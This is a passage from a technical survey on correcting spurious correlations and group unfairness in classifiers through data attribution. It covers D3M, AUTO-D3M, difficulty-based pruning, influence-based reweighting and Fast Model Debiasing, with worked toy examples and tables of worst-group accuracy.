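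A small trusted validation set makes the separation easier. POTER, the method of Jo and colleagues, compares training images with validation images that have correct class and group labels. For images labelled "waterbird", the reference is a set of real waterbirds on land. POTER finds the closest overall matching between the training images and the reference images in a pre-trained network's feature space, and gives more weight to training images that fit the reference well. It gives less weight to mislabelled landbirds on land, which are the wrong kind of bird, and to typical waterbirds on water, which have the wrong background.

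POTER also worked when all the wrong labels were in the bias-conflicting groups. With 60% of those groups' labels flipped, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 78.3%, while KNN-RAD's fell to 7.5%. Correcting labels by neighbours is unreliable here because most of a rare image's nearest neighbours may be mislabelled too. *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (2024), which proposes a correction of this kind, also assumes that the network was trained on clean data.

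Influence scores on other images can also help separate bias-conflicting images from mislabelled ones. In the modified ten-image example, the bias-conflicting training image has an influence of +0.54 on a test waterbird with a plain background and features (0.5, 0), and the mislabelled one has an influence of −0.22. The signs differ because only the bias-conflicting image trains the model to link the bird's shape to the correct label. Someone who can cut out the birds in a few correctly labelled test images could therefore compute the flagged images' influence on those cutouts. This suggestion comes from a toy example and would need testing on a real network with known label errors.

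The flagged set is usually small enough to check by eye, with at most 200 images for Waterbirds. A person can correct the wrong labels, keep the unusual but correctly labelled images, and run the scoring again before fine-tuning. Images that people disagree about need the most care. The detector in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* recovered only 11–18% of the wrong labels on such images, compared with 39% on clearer ones.

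## Removing the training images that harm the worst-served group

Fine-tuning on bias-conflicting images gives the exceptions more weight. The opposite approach is to delete the training images that make the classifier fail on the exceptions, then retrain the classifier. Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M) picks those images by their estimated effect on the groups with the highest loss. *Better than Balancing*, a workshop paper, introduced the idea, and *Improving Subgroup Robustness via Data Selection* (Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2024) presented its final version.

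### How D3M scores a training image

D3M needs group labels on a validation set but not on the training set. It starts from TRAK coefficients, where τ(z)ᵢ estimates how much training image i adds to the margin on validation image z. The method has four steps:

1. For each group g, average the coefficients over the group's validation images. The result, τ(g)ᵢ, estimates how much training image i adds to the group's average margin.
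2. Combine the groups into one alignment score Aᵢ for each training image.
3. Remove every training image with a negative alignment score.
4. Retrain on the images that remain.

The alignment score is

Aᵢ = Σ_g exp(βℓ_g) τ(g)ᵢ / Σ_g exp(βℓ_g),

where ℓ_g is the average loss of an ordinarily trained classifier on group g. The weights are the slopes of (1/β) log Σ_g exp(βℓ_g), a smooth approximation to the largest group loss.

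The temperature β sets how much extra weight the score gives to groups with high losses. At β = 0 all groups count equally, and as β grows, the weight shifts towards the worst group until almost nothing else counts. Jain and colleagues use β = 1 without tuning it, because a classifier may do badly on more than one group. With β = 1, a group counts about twice as much as one whose loss is 0.7 lower.

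In this invented example, a classifier has an average loss of 1.5 on waterbirds on land and 0.1 on waterbirds on water. With β = 1, the two groups get weights of 0.80 and 0.20.

| Training image | τ, waterbirds on land | τ, waterbirds on water | A at β = 0 | A at β = 1 | A at very large β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | +5 | +1 | +3.0 | +4.21 | +5.0 |
| Landbird on land | −2 | +1 | −0.5 | −1.41 | −2.0 |
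| Waterbird on water, bird barely visible | −1 | +2 | +0.5 | −0.41 | −1.0 |
| Waterbird on water, bird large and clear | −0.2 | +2 | +0.9 | +0.24 | −0.2 |
| Gull labelled "landbird" | −3 | −4 | −3.5 | −3.20 | −3.0 |

D3M removes two images at β = 0, three at β = 1 and four when β is very large. It always removes the gull image, which harms both groups. It removes the picture with the barely visible bird only when the failing group counts for more than the other.

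Adding up the coefficients predicts the result of each choice. Removing the three images at β = 1 should raise the average margin by 6 on waterbirds on land and by 1 on waterbirds on water. Removing the fourth as well would raise the failing group's average margin by only another 0.2 and lower the other group's by 2.

### Results on known biases

Jain and colleagues tested D3M on Waterbirds, two CelebA tasks and MultiNLI, a text dataset. CelebA-Blond is the hair-colour task. In CelebA-Age the classifier sorts people into young and old, and the training set has too many young women and old men. These are the worst-group accuracies:

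| Method | Group labels needed | CelebA-Age | CelebA-Blond | Waterbirds | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 56.7% | 45.9% | 57.9% | 67.2% |
| AUTO-D3M | None | 76.0% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 75.0% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation | 61.0% | 81.6% | 63.6% | 72.6% |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation | 70.4% | 88.4% | 89.0% | 74.7% |
| D3M | Validation | 75.6% | 90.0% | 87.2% | 76.0% |
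| Balancing by resampling | Training and validation | 75.6% | 88.4% | 81.2% | 68.4% |
| Balancing by discarding | Training and validation | 68.5% | 88.3% | 85.5% | 67.8% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 74.8% | 90.6% | 72.5% | 77.7% |

Among the methods that need only validation group labels, D3M did best on every dataset except Waterbirds, where last-layer retraining reached 89.0%. Last-layer retraining had an advantage there because it trains on the validation images, which include 133 waterbirds on land, compared with 56 in the training set.

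Some of the comparison figures in Jain and colleagues' paper are low. *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning* (Mulchandani and Kim, 2025) lists 86.7% for Just Train Twice on Waterbirds and 86.0% for group DRO. Jain and colleagues used a ResNet-18 rather than the larger ResNet-50 common in this literature, which may explain part of the gap. D3M's lead over those two methods is therefore uncertain, but its 29-point gain over ordinary training of the same network is not in doubt.

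Losses in other groups partly offset the worst group's gain. Balanced accuracy, the average over all groups, rose from 83.4% to 91.5% on Waterbirds, from 82.6% to 91.1% on CelebA-Blond and from 78.0% to 81.1% on CelebA-Age. CelebA-Age has four groups, so its average rise of 3.1 points amounts to a total of about 12 points. The worst group alone gained at least 19, so the other three must have lost at least 6 points between them. The same calculation gives a loss of at least 10 points on CelebA-Blond and no loss on Waterbirds.

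The scores are expensive to compute. Jain and colleagues averaged TRAK over 100 networks.

### Which images D3M removes

The CelebA-Age training set has about 40,000 images in the majority groups and 10,000 in the minority groups, so balancing it means removing 30,000 images. D3M got better results after removing about 10,000. (The paper's introduction says 2.4 times fewer than balancing, which would be 12,500.) Jain and colleagues also tried removing random images and removing random images from only the majority groups. D3M improved worst-group accuracy with fewer removals than either method. The comparison with random majority images matters most because it shows that the scores do more than identify the majority groups.

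To see what the flagged images had in common, they combined each age label with CelebA's other annotations and averaged the alignment scores within each combination. Five combinations had the most negative averages:

- young with grey hair
- young with blond hair
- old with a five o'clock shadow
- old with bushy eyebrows
- old with sideburns.

Jain and colleagues looked at random samples from the worst combinations and found labelling errors in a large fraction of them. The only error they describe is platinum blond hair labelled as grey. The age classifier isn't trained on hair labels, so this error cannot have caused the bias. Wrong age labels could have caused it, but they don't report how many of the errors were in age labels.

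Removing all five combinations and retraining gave a worst-group accuracy of 68.4%, about 12 points above ordinary training but 7 below D3M. Individual images can differ from their combination's average score, so each combination presumably includes some that help the worst group. The result is also nearly the same as the 68.5% from balancing. Sideburns and five o'clock shadows belong mostly to men, and old men are a majority group, so having fewer majority images may explain much of the gain. Removing an equal number of random images from the same groups would test this.

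### Choosing how many images to remove

Jain and colleagues consider two ways to choose how many images to remove. The first tries several numbers and keeps the one that gives the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set. The second removes every image with a negative score, which requires retraining only once. On CelebA-Age, the second method removed slightly more images than was optimal.

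The ten-image example from earlier shows how the rule can go too far. It has nine bias-aligned training images and one bias-conflicting image. Take one aligned and one conflicting test image as the two groups, with losses of 0.07 and 0.71, and use influence scores in place of TRAK coefficients. At β = 1 the group weights are 0.344 and 0.656, so each aligned training image has an alignment score of

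0.344 × 0.099 − 0.656 × 0.168 = −0.076.

All nine aligned images have this negative score, so the rule removes them all. When refit on the one remaining image, the classifier gives the aligned test image a score of −0.12 and gets it wrong, which reverses the bias. The classifier gets both test images right when only seven or eight of the aligned images are removed.

The rule fails here because the scores apply to the original classifier. As aligned images are removed, the bias shrinks and the remaining aligned images stop doing harm. Removing the images in batches and recomputing the scores each time should avoid this, but TRAK would need a new set of networks for every batch.

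A smaller problem with searching for the best number of images to remove is that the validation accuracy for the chosen number tends to be too high. If ten candidate numbers are equally good and each measured accuracy has a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest of the ten measurements will exceed the true accuracy by about 3 points on average. The final accuracy should therefore be measured on images that were not used in the search.

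The retraining should also start from scratch. To save time, *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) instead trained existing networks for another 70 epochs without the images that introduced the spurious pattern. On all three of its datasets, the networks relied on the pattern about as much as before.

### Splitting a class without group labels

AUTO-D3M replaces the validation group labels with groups it finds itself. Jain and colleagues assume that a group with its own failure depends on different training images from the rest of its class. For each class, the method does the following:

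1. Stack the coefficient vectors τ(z) of the class's validation images into a matrix T, with one row per validation image and one column per training image.
2. Find the first principal component v of T, the direction along which the rows differ most.
3. Compute τ(z)ᵀv for each validation image, and put the images at or above a threshold λ in one pseudo-group and the others in a second.
4. Run D3M with these pseudo-groups.

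The invented example with five training images shows why this can work. Suppose the validation waterbirds form two tight clusters, with the coefficients in the two τ columns. The first principal component then points along the difference between the clusters, (4, −3, −3, −2.2, 1). Waterbirds on land have a projection of about +26 and waterbirds on water about −13, so any threshold in between separates them. The entries largest in magnitude belong to the training images whose effects differ most between the two groups. The mislabelled gull has the smallest because it harms both groups.

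InfEmbed groups test images by the same kind of information as AUTO-D3M, but it can return many slices. AUTO-D3M always divides a class in two, even if the class has no hidden groups or has three.

Without group labels, AUTO-D3M reached 81.0% on Waterbirds and 83.8% on CelebA-Blond, about 6 points below D3M on both. On CelebA-Age the two methods were about equal. Kumar reports a similar gain on Waterbirds from a method that needs much less computation. It flags the training images whose predicted class changes under a fixed perturbation. Rebalancing the training set with the flagged images raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using the true group labels. Someone who only wants a better classifier may not need attribution scores, though this method doesn't show which majority images cause the harm.

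The "automatic" version still required some manual choices. Jain and colleagues set λ so that the pseudo-group with lower accuracy contained 35% of the class's validation images. This makes sense only if the real group is about that size. In a validation set with the same mix as the Waterbirds training set, only 5% of the waterbirds would be on land, so at least six of every seven images in the pseudo-group would show waterbirds on water.

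For MultiNLI, they looked through the components and chose one that separated sentences with negation words from those without. Negation is the known spurious feature in that dataset, so the 75.0% in the table depends on knowing the bias beforehand.

Poor pseudo-groups can lower worst-group accuracy. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) tried many ways of dividing four datasets into groups, and with some of them, group DRO and resampling did worse on this measure than no correction. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) checked the group labels from SpRAy, a method that clusters heat maps, and found that as few as 20% of the labels for minority groups were correct. Neither paper tested AUTO-D3M, but both results are good reasons to look at the images at each end of the component before removing anything.

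### Biases in ImageNet

ImageNet has no group labels, so Jain and colleagues used the first principal component to look for biases in seven of its classes. Images at opposite ends of the component differed in ways a person could name. For example, tench (a fish) appeared with people at one end and without them at the other, and cauliflower was cooked at one end and uncooked at the other.

They then corrected one class at a time. For D3M, they sorted the validation images into groups by hand according to the pattern they had seen, and for AUTO-D3M they used the pseudo-groups. The paper gives exact worst-group accuracies for four classes:

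| Class | Split by | Ordinary training | D3M | AUTO-D3M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red wolf | Red coat or not | 22.6% | 52.4% | 39.3% |
| Tench | People present or not | 78.1% | 86.9% | 80.0% |
| Cauliflower | Cooked or not | 63.6% | 79.6% | 79.4% |
| Strawberry | On a plate or not | 35.6% | 51.9% | 50.5% |

Overall ImageNet accuracy stayed within 0.3 points of its original 64.0%. Each class has only 50 test images, so a single image changes a group's accuracy by at least 2 points. AUTO-D3M's gain on tench is smaller than that, but its gains on the other three classes are much larger.

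When the alignment score covered only the class under correction, the rule for choosing how many images to remove took out too many. A likely reason is that an image can slightly lower the margin on tench and still be useful for another of the 1,000 classes. Jain and colleagues instead searched for the best number using held-out images. Correcting every class this way would require a search and several retrainings per class, and the corrections might interfere with one another.

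### Why a smaller training set can be better

Learning theory normally predicts that more data gives a better classifier. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) explains why discarding data can instead lower error on the worst-served group. The explanation covers linear classifiers that put the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples of both classes. Logistic regression approaches the same boundary when a line can separate the classes.

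A larger sample reaches further into the tails of its distribution. For a normal distribution, the most extreme of n examples lies roughly √(2 log n) standard deviations from the mean, which is 4.0 for 3,498 examples and 2.8 for 56. If two classes had these sizes, the boundary halfway between their nearest examples would sit about 0.6 standard deviations too close to the smaller class. Discarding examples from the larger class moves the boundary back. When a distribution has no tails, such as a uniform one, discarding examples makes no difference.

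In this theory, only the outermost examples affect the boundary, so deleting typical images of the larger group has no effect, while deleting a few extreme ones can be enough. This is consistent with D3M succeeding with a third as many removals as balancing.

Removing majority images also has a different effect from giving them less weight. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) found that making a network larger lowered its worst-group error when majority images were removed but raised it when they were given less weight. On CelebA, a large network trained on the reduced dataset had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for a small network trained with reweighting. Their average errors were nearly the same.

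### Pruning by difficulty

Data pruning usually discards images that a classifier doesn't need. Most pruning methods rank images by difficulty, often measured as the distance between the predicted probabilities and the label early in training. Measuring difficulty this way takes one short training run, so if difficulty were enough to find the harmful images, there would be little reason to compute influence.

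Mulchandani and Kim found that a spurious correlation can come almost entirely from the hardest training images. They drew a vertical line through 100 training images of one CIFAR-10 class (0.2% of the training set) and through all test images of a second class. The network assigned nearly all the marked test images to the first class when the 100 training images were the hardest of their class, but misclassified almost none when they were the easiest. The network initially learned the line from the easy images too, but later stopped relying on it because the objects were enough to classify them. The line remained useful for fitting the labels of the hard images.

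They also trained a classifier to tell men from women in CelebA portraits, using a training set in which only men wore glasses. Removing the hardest 10% of the men with glasses greatly improved accuracy on women with glasses, while removing the easiest 97% did not help. The paper reports that the hardest 10% made up 1% of the training set, but the group sizes in its appendix (2,500 men with glasses among 10,000 images) make it 2.5%.

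In that experiment, glasses had little effect on which images were hard, so one can remove the hardest images of each class without knowing who wears glasses. This is risky when the spurious feature is strong. In Waterbirds, the scenery makes most majority-group images easy, so the hardest images are mainly from the minority groups, and removing them would make the bias worse. Mulchandani and Kim instead used group labels to remove the hardest images within the majority groups. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.8% to 90.9%, and average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 92.5%. They also made the two classes equal in size, which means discarding at least 2,569 landbirds, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from choosing the hardest images.

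Fazla and Hashemi give a condition for when difficulty reflects the spurious feature. Let α be the share of images that follow the correlation, and let S and B be the strengths of the scenery and the bird as signals. In their simplified model of a network, if

S × (2α − 1) > B,

then early in training every bias-aligned image has an expected loss below log 2, and every bias-conflicting image has one above it, however clear the bird is. For Waterbirds α is 0.95, so the condition holds once the scenery's signal is 11% stronger than the bird's. Using separate difficulty scores for scenery and bird, they chose 10% of the Waterbirds training set, about 480 images. Ordinary training on those images raised worst-group accuracy by 11.3 points.

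Keeping the hardest images is not a reliable rule either. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, trained networks on subsets of ten datasets chosen by five difficulty scores. These are worst-group accuracies on four of the image datasets after keeping 40% of the images, with difficulty measured by the distance between prediction and label:

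| Dataset | Random | Hardest | Easiest | Random with balanced groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 58.2% | 74.6% | 30.2% | 83.3% |
| MetaShift | 73.8% | 78.5% | 58.6% | 78.5% |
| UrbanCars, misleading objects | 52.0% | 54.0% | 49.6% | 61.6% |
| CelebA hair colour | 58.9% | 38.3% | 79.0% | 71.1% |

The usual order is reversed on CelebA. This may be because hair colour is partly a matter of judgement, so many of the hardest portraits may have doubtful labels.

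Dharmasiri and colleagues also found that a less biased subset doesn't always produce a more robust classifier. When they kept the same number of images from each group, choosing the hardest images gave worse results than choosing at random. Some hard images are mislabelled or too unusual to help the classifier generalize. For very small subsets, leaving out the hardest 3% helped.

D3M avoids part of this problem because the sign of each score indicates whether a training image helps or harms the failing group. A waterbird on land and a mislabelled gull may be equally hard for a network to classify, but the first helps that group and the second harms it. This works only if the validation labels are right and the attribution scores have the correct signs.

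*DRoP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2025) presents an alternative that needs less computation and selects images at random within each class. The number of images it keeps from each class is proportional to that class's validation error. Suppose two classes have 1,000 images each, with validation accuracies of 90% and 60%, and we want to keep half of the data. The errors are 10% and 40%, so the method keeps 200 images of the first class and 800 of the second. When the method removed half of CIFAR-100, a 100-class dataset related to CIFAR-10, the accuracy of the worst class rose from 35.8% to 45.4%, while average accuracy fell by less than 6 percentage points.

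Vysogorets and colleagues report that random removal with quotas achieves about the same worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds as Just Train Twice and similar methods. It is therefore a good baseline to compare D3M against where group labels exist.

### When removal is the wrong correction

Removing images cannot supply examples that the dataset lacks. Balancing Waterbirds by discarding images leaves 56 in each group, or 224 in total. If every waterbird in the training set were on water, deleting images would not teach the classifier about waterbirds on land. *BiasEdit* (2026) addresses this case by making new images. It uses a vision-language model to find attributes that often appear with a class, then edits them in existing photographs. This improves classifiers even when all the training images are bias-aligned.

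Harmful images can also contain useful information. In the ten-image example, each aligned image helps the failing test image through its shape and harms it through its background. Deleting an aligned image removes both effects, whereas replacing its background would remove only the harm.

Removal can also create a new badly served group. Young people with grey hair are rare, and many of those in CelebA-Age presumably have the right age label. A classifier trained without them may well classify every grey-haired person as old. Worst-group accuracy would not reveal this, because the CelebA-Age groups record only age and gender. Before deleting a recognisable kind of image, it is worth setting some aside as an extra test group.

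Collecting new images can help a group that has too few, but Moayeri, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Spuriosity Rankings* that more data of the same kind leaves the correlation between a class and a spurious cue in place. They instead rank the existing images in each class by how strongly each shows a spurious cue, such as water behind an otter, and refit the final layer on the images that show it least. All the images remain available for learning features, but a person has to decide which cues are spurious. For ImageNet, people examined 5,000 pairs of a class and a network feature and judged 630 of them spurious.

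Adding training data from another source can improve accuracy for one group and reduce it for another. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, tested this with intensive-care records instead of images. They trained models on 1,000 patients from one hospital and added 1,000 from another. At one hospital, every addition improved accuracy overall and for white and Black patients but reduced it for patients recorded as "other". Neither raising a group's share of the training data nor choosing hospitals with similar patients had a statistically significant relationship with the group's accuracy.

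Accuracy was more closely related to whether the model predicted the outcome about as often as it occurred in the group. Tan and colleagues got the best results by combining new data with calibration, which adjusts a trained model's probabilities to match observed frequencies. For images, it would be sensible to add a few hundred pictures from the new source first, retrain several times, and check every group before collecting the rest.

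## Reweighting the data or updating the trained model

Removing an image sets its weight in training to zero. Influence scores also estimate the effect of smaller changes in weight, so people use them to choose a weight for every training image and then retrain, or they skip the retraining and apply the estimated effect directly to the trained network. Most of these methods are designed to close a gap between groups, whereas D3M lowers the loss of the group the model performs worst on.

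### Influence on a gap between groups

In the influence score, ∇L(z) converts the estimated movement of the network's weights into a change in test loss. For any other measure M that varies smoothly with the weights, replace that gradient with the gradient of M:

s_M(z′) = ∇M(θ̂)ᵀH⁻¹∇L(z′).

Removing z′ changes M by about s_M(z′)/n. If M is a gap that should be small, a positive score still means the image helps, because removing it would widen the gap.

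Two common measures compare positive predictions (ŷ = 1, such as "blond") for people with attribute a = 0 and a = 1:

- Demographic parity requires equal rates of positive predictions, P(ŷ = 1 | a = 0) = P(ŷ = 1 | a = 1).
- Equality of opportunity requires equal rates among people whose true label is positive, P(ŷ = 1 | a = 0, y = 1) = P(ŷ = 1 | a = 1, y = 1).

Demographic parity is a poor goal for CelebA, where even a perfect classifier would label women blond 22 percentage points more often than men, because a far larger share of the women are blond. Li and Liu (2022), in *Achieving Fairness at No Utility Cost via Data Reweighing with Influence*, point out that when the true rates differ between groups, achieving demographic parity always reduces accuracy. Equality of opportunity only requires the classifier to recognise blond men as often as blond women, which a perfect classifier does.

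Definitions of equality of opportunity vary between papers. *IFFair* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines it by the false positive rate, which is calculated among people whose true label is negative.

The share of positive predictions changes in jumps as the weights move, so it has no useful gradient. For equality of opportunity, Li and Liu replace it with the average loss on each group's positive examples. The gap is then a difference between two averages, and so is its influence score:

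s_gap(z′) = s(z′, worse-served group) − s(z′, better-served group).

Anyone who has already averaged influence scores by group only needs to subtract them.

A gap between groups can also close because the model gets worse on the better-served group. If two groups have losses of 0.1 and 0.5, raising the first to 0.5 closes the gap without helping either group. Methods that target a gap therefore need some limit on the overall loss.

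### Choosing weights with a linear programme

Li and Liu set such a limit. Let G be the current gap on a validation set, gᵢ the estimated change in the gap from removing training example i, and uᵢ the estimated change in total validation loss. Their method chooses the share wᵢ of each example's weight to take away by solving

minimise Σ wᵢ, subject to Σ wᵢgᵢ = −G, Σ wᵢuᵢ ≤ 0 and 0 ≤ wᵢ ≤ 1.

It then retrains with weights 1 − wᵢ. The first constraint closes the gap exactly, because going further would open a gap in the other direction. The second keeps the validation loss from rising. Only the validation examples need attribute labels.

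This invented problem has four training images and a gap of 0.08 between waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water. The last two columns give the weights that two methods find, relative to an ordinary weight of 1.

| Training image | Change in gap if removed | Change in loss if removed | Weight, linear programme | Weight, smallest changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water, bird barely visible | −0.07 | +0.02 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
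| Landbird on land | −0.04 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Gull labelled "landbird" | −0.03 | −0.01 | 0 | 0.86 |
| Waterbird on land | +0.10 | +0.03 | 1 | 1.46 |

The linear programme is easy to solve by hand. Removing the barely visible waterbird narrows the gap most but raises the loss by 0.02, while removing the mislabelled gull lowers the loss by only 0.01. Removing the gull therefore offsets the rise in loss from removing half of the waterbird's weight. Together these changes narrow the gap by 0.035 + 0.03 = 0.065. Removing 0.015/0.04 = 0.375 of the landbird's weight narrows it by the remaining 0.015. Without the limit on the loss, the solution would be to remove the whole waterbird and a quarter of the landbird, and the loss would rise by 0.02.

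Taking weight away from training examples is enough because, when training without a penalty reaches a minimum, the examples' gradients cancel out, so taking weight from some examples moves the classifier in the same directions as adding weight to others. Li and Liu prove that some choice of example weights lowers the estimated gap without raising the estimated loss. Their proof requires that the gap and the loss have gradients in different directions, and that the training gradients together cover every direction in which the classifier's parameters can move. The second condition requires at least as many examples as parameters, which excludes a whole ResNet-18 trained on Waterbirds, though not necessarily its last layer.

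The programme can also have no solution when a good correction exists. In the ten-image example, the loss is 0.71 on the conflicting test image and 0.07 on the aligned one, a gap of 0.64. Each aligned training image narrows the gap by an estimated 0.027 when removed, so closing it would take 24 removals, and there are only nine such images. In fact, removing eight and refitting closes the gap completely. (Both losses are then 0.41, so part of the improvement comes from doing worse on the aligned image.)

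When the programme has no solution, Li and Liu instead minimise the gap under a cap on the total weight removed. They also use validation data to choose how tight to make both constraints, because the estimates are less accurate for large changes.

The experiments used four tabular datasets, covering income, reoffending, crime and credit, and no image datasets. In most cases, the gap shrank while accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. For neural networks, influence was computed only for the last layer, and only that layer was retrained.

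### Fitting weights with FairIF

Wang, Wu and He (2022), in *FairIF*, allow weights to rise as well as fall, and test the result on images. Their method also needs attribute labels only on a validation set. It looks at the true positive rate (the share of positive examples that the classifier gets right) and the true negative rate (the same for negative examples). The method changes the weight of training image i from 1/n to 1/n + εᵢ, where the εᵢ minimise

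(G₊ + Σ εᵢaᵢ)² + (G₋ + Σ εᵢbᵢ)² + λ|ε|.

G₊ and G₋ are the gaps between the two groups in the two rates, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the estimated changes in G₊ and G₋ per unit of weight added to image i. A smooth approximation makes the rates differentiable. The last term keeps the weight changes small, which is also where the influence estimates are most reliable.

When there is only one gap to close, the solution changes each image's weight in proportion to its influence on that gap. The last column of the four-image table shows the changes that close the gap with the smallest sum of squares. More than half of the correction comes from giving the waterbird on land extra weight, which Li and Liu's programme does not allow. The mislabelled gull keeps most of its weight because it has little effect on the gap, even though it harms the classifier. Label errors are therefore worth fixing before fitting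 weights this way.

On CelebA, FairIF reduced the equality-of-opportunity gap between blond women and blond men from 49.8 to 31.5 points with a ResNet-18, while accuracy fell from 95.41% to 95.37%. It gave more weight to blond men and less to blond women, although it had no attribute labels for the training images. On FairFace, a collection of face photographs, the task was to classify gender with similar accuracy for Black and White people. The gap fell from 6.1 to 1.1 points, and accuracy from 86.68% to 86.63%.

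Two of the reported CelebA figures are inconsistent. The paper gives a true positive rate gap of 0.3145 and an average odds difference of 0.122, defined as the mean of the gaps in the true positive and true negative rates. With that true positive gap, the mean can't be below 0.157. At least one of the two figures must be wrong, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

The improvement also depends on the network. When Wang and colleagues started from pretrained networks, the CelebA gap shrank by 24% for a ResNet-18, 8% for a ResNet-34, and 10% for a ResNet-50.

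A small validation set weakens the method. With a tenth of CelebA's validation images, the gap was 47.5 points, barely smaller than with ordinary training, and accuracy fell to 93.17%. A set that small would contain only about 15 to 30 blond men, too few to estimate their true positive rate well.

Wang and colleagues compared FairIF with Li and Liu's method on tabular data and on coloured handwritten digits. They left Li and Liu's method out of the CelebA and FairFace comparisons because it needed too much computation.

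### Newer reweighting methods

IFFair, a 2025 method by Yang and colleagues, uses the difference between a training example's influence on two groups. One version gives the same reduced weight to every example that harms the disadvantaged group and helps the other. A second version sets individual weights with a linear programme. In tests with logistic regression on seven tabular datasets and four fairness measures, the first version cut the gap between groups by more than half in 17 of 28 cases, and the second did so in 19. IFFair computes its scores from groups in the training data, so that data needs attribute labels too.

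*What Is The Performance Ceiling of My Classifier?* (2025) replaces each training example's single score with a list of its effects on each class. It uses these lists to check whether the classifier can still improve on some classes without getting worse on others, and finds suitable weights with a linear programme. The same approach could presumably use the four Waterbirds groups instead of classes. Requiring that no group's loss rise would prevent the reweighting from closing a gap between groups by making one of them worse.

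Checking every group matters because reweighting can harm one of them with little change in overall accuracy. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, simulated data with different group sizes and outcome rates. Reweighting reduced underestimation for one group but introduced it for another, while overall accuracy hardly changed. The pattern appeared with six kinds of classifier, from logistic regression to neural networks. The study covered reweighting in general, not weights based on influence.

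### Dropping examples without retraining

The simplest direct update adds the estimated effect of dropping some examples to the trained weights:

θ_new = θ̂ + (1/n) × H⁻¹ × Σ ∇L(z_m),

where the sum covers the examples to drop. Sattigeri, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Fair Infinitesimal Jackknife* (2022), use this update to reduce a fairness gap. Their method, Fair-IJ, works as follows:

1. Estimate H⁻¹∇M, where M is the gap on a validation set.
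2. Take its dot product with each training gradient to get every example's influence on the gap.
3. Apply the update for the most harmful example, then for the two most harmful, and so on.
4. Stop when the gap on the validation set stops shrinking.

Dropping harmful examples has to stop early because the estimate assumes that the gap changes linearly as they are removed. Under that assumption, dropping all of them gives the smallest gap, but the estimate can fall below zero, which is impossible for a real gap. Once the estimate reaches zero, dropping more examples shifts the disadvantage to the other group.

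Sattigeri and colleagues estimate H⁻¹ with WoodFisher, which builds the estimate from the training gradients one at a time. The estimate can be off by a constant factor, so they choose that factor using validation data. The paper's printed formula also leaves out a factor of 1/n, which matters to anyone writing their own code. With an averaged Hessian, omitting it would make the step for Waterbirds 4,795 times too large.

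Fair-IJ reduced the demographic parity gap from 0.18 to 0.01 on the Adult income dataset and from 0.22 to 0.01 on a dataset about public health insurance. In detecting toxic language in online comments, it reduced the gap from 0.17 to 0.03. In another test on the comments, with a linear classifier on top of the language model BERT, the gap fell from 0.246 to 0.011 and balanced accuracy fell from 58.4% to 57.1%. Guessing would score 50%, so balanced accuracy had little room to fall. Sattigeri and colleagues did not test Fair-IJ on images.

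### Fast Model Debiasing

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Model Debias with Machine Unlearning*, apply a similar update to image classifiers. Their method, Fast Model Debiasing (FMD), measures bias with counterfactual pairs, meaning two inputs that differ only in the suspected attribute. The bias is the average absolute change in the predicted probability when the attribute changes:

B = (1/k) × Σ |p(xᵢ, a) − p(xᵢ, ā)|,

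where k is the number of pairs, and a and ā are the two values of the attribute. Using ∇B in the influence formula shows how much each training image contributes to the bias. In a test with coloured handwritten threes and eights, the most harmful training images were bias-aligned and the most helpful were bias-conflicting. The helpful images also had larger scores, as in the ten-image example.

FMD could remove the harmful images' estimated effects as Fair-IJ does, but Chen and colleagues go further and replace each image z with its counterfactual z̄. The corresponding Newton-type step is

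θ_new = θ̂ + (1/n) × H⁻¹ × Σ (∇L(z) − ∇L(z̄)).

(Their formula also leaves out the 1/n.) Swapping works better than removal because whatever the two images share largely cancels out, leaving mainly the effect of the attribute. In the ten-image example, swapping the backgrounds of two aligned images and refitting corrects the conflicting test image, which would otherwise take seven removals:

| Aligned images swapped | Test output after the update | Test output after refitting | Background weight after the update | Background weight after refitting |
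|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.19 | −0.19 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 1 | +0.01 | −0.01 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| 2 | +0.21 | +0.12 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| 4 | +0.62 | +0.33 | −0.14 | 0 |

The update overshoots in this example, whereas it undershot for removals. Four swaps balance the data, and refitting then gives the background no weight, but the update makes that weight negative, which reverses the bias. Applying 75% of the step would bring the weight almost exactly to zero.

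### A small set of pairs instead of the training data

For the main results, FMD applies the same formula to pairs of images from a small separate dataset, rather than using the training images' influence scores. It updates the last layer one pair at a time with a fixed inverse Hessian. For coloured MNIST, Chen and colleagues used 5,000 images and recoloured each digit to make its counterfactual. For CelebA, they used 200 portraits for the hair-colour task and 182 for predicting whether annotators had rated the person attractive. They couldn't change only a person's gender in a photograph, so they paired each portrait with one of another person who had the same label, the opposite gender and otherwise similar annotations.

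The next table gives test accuracy for coloured MNIST and worst-group accuracy for CelebA. The last column gives the most accurate of the methods compared with FMD. Rebias and LDR are debiasing methods that train a new network.

| Task | Before | After FMD | FMD time | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST, 0.5% bias-conflicting | 38.59% | 71.70% | 59 s | 71.24% in 1,799 s (Rebias) |
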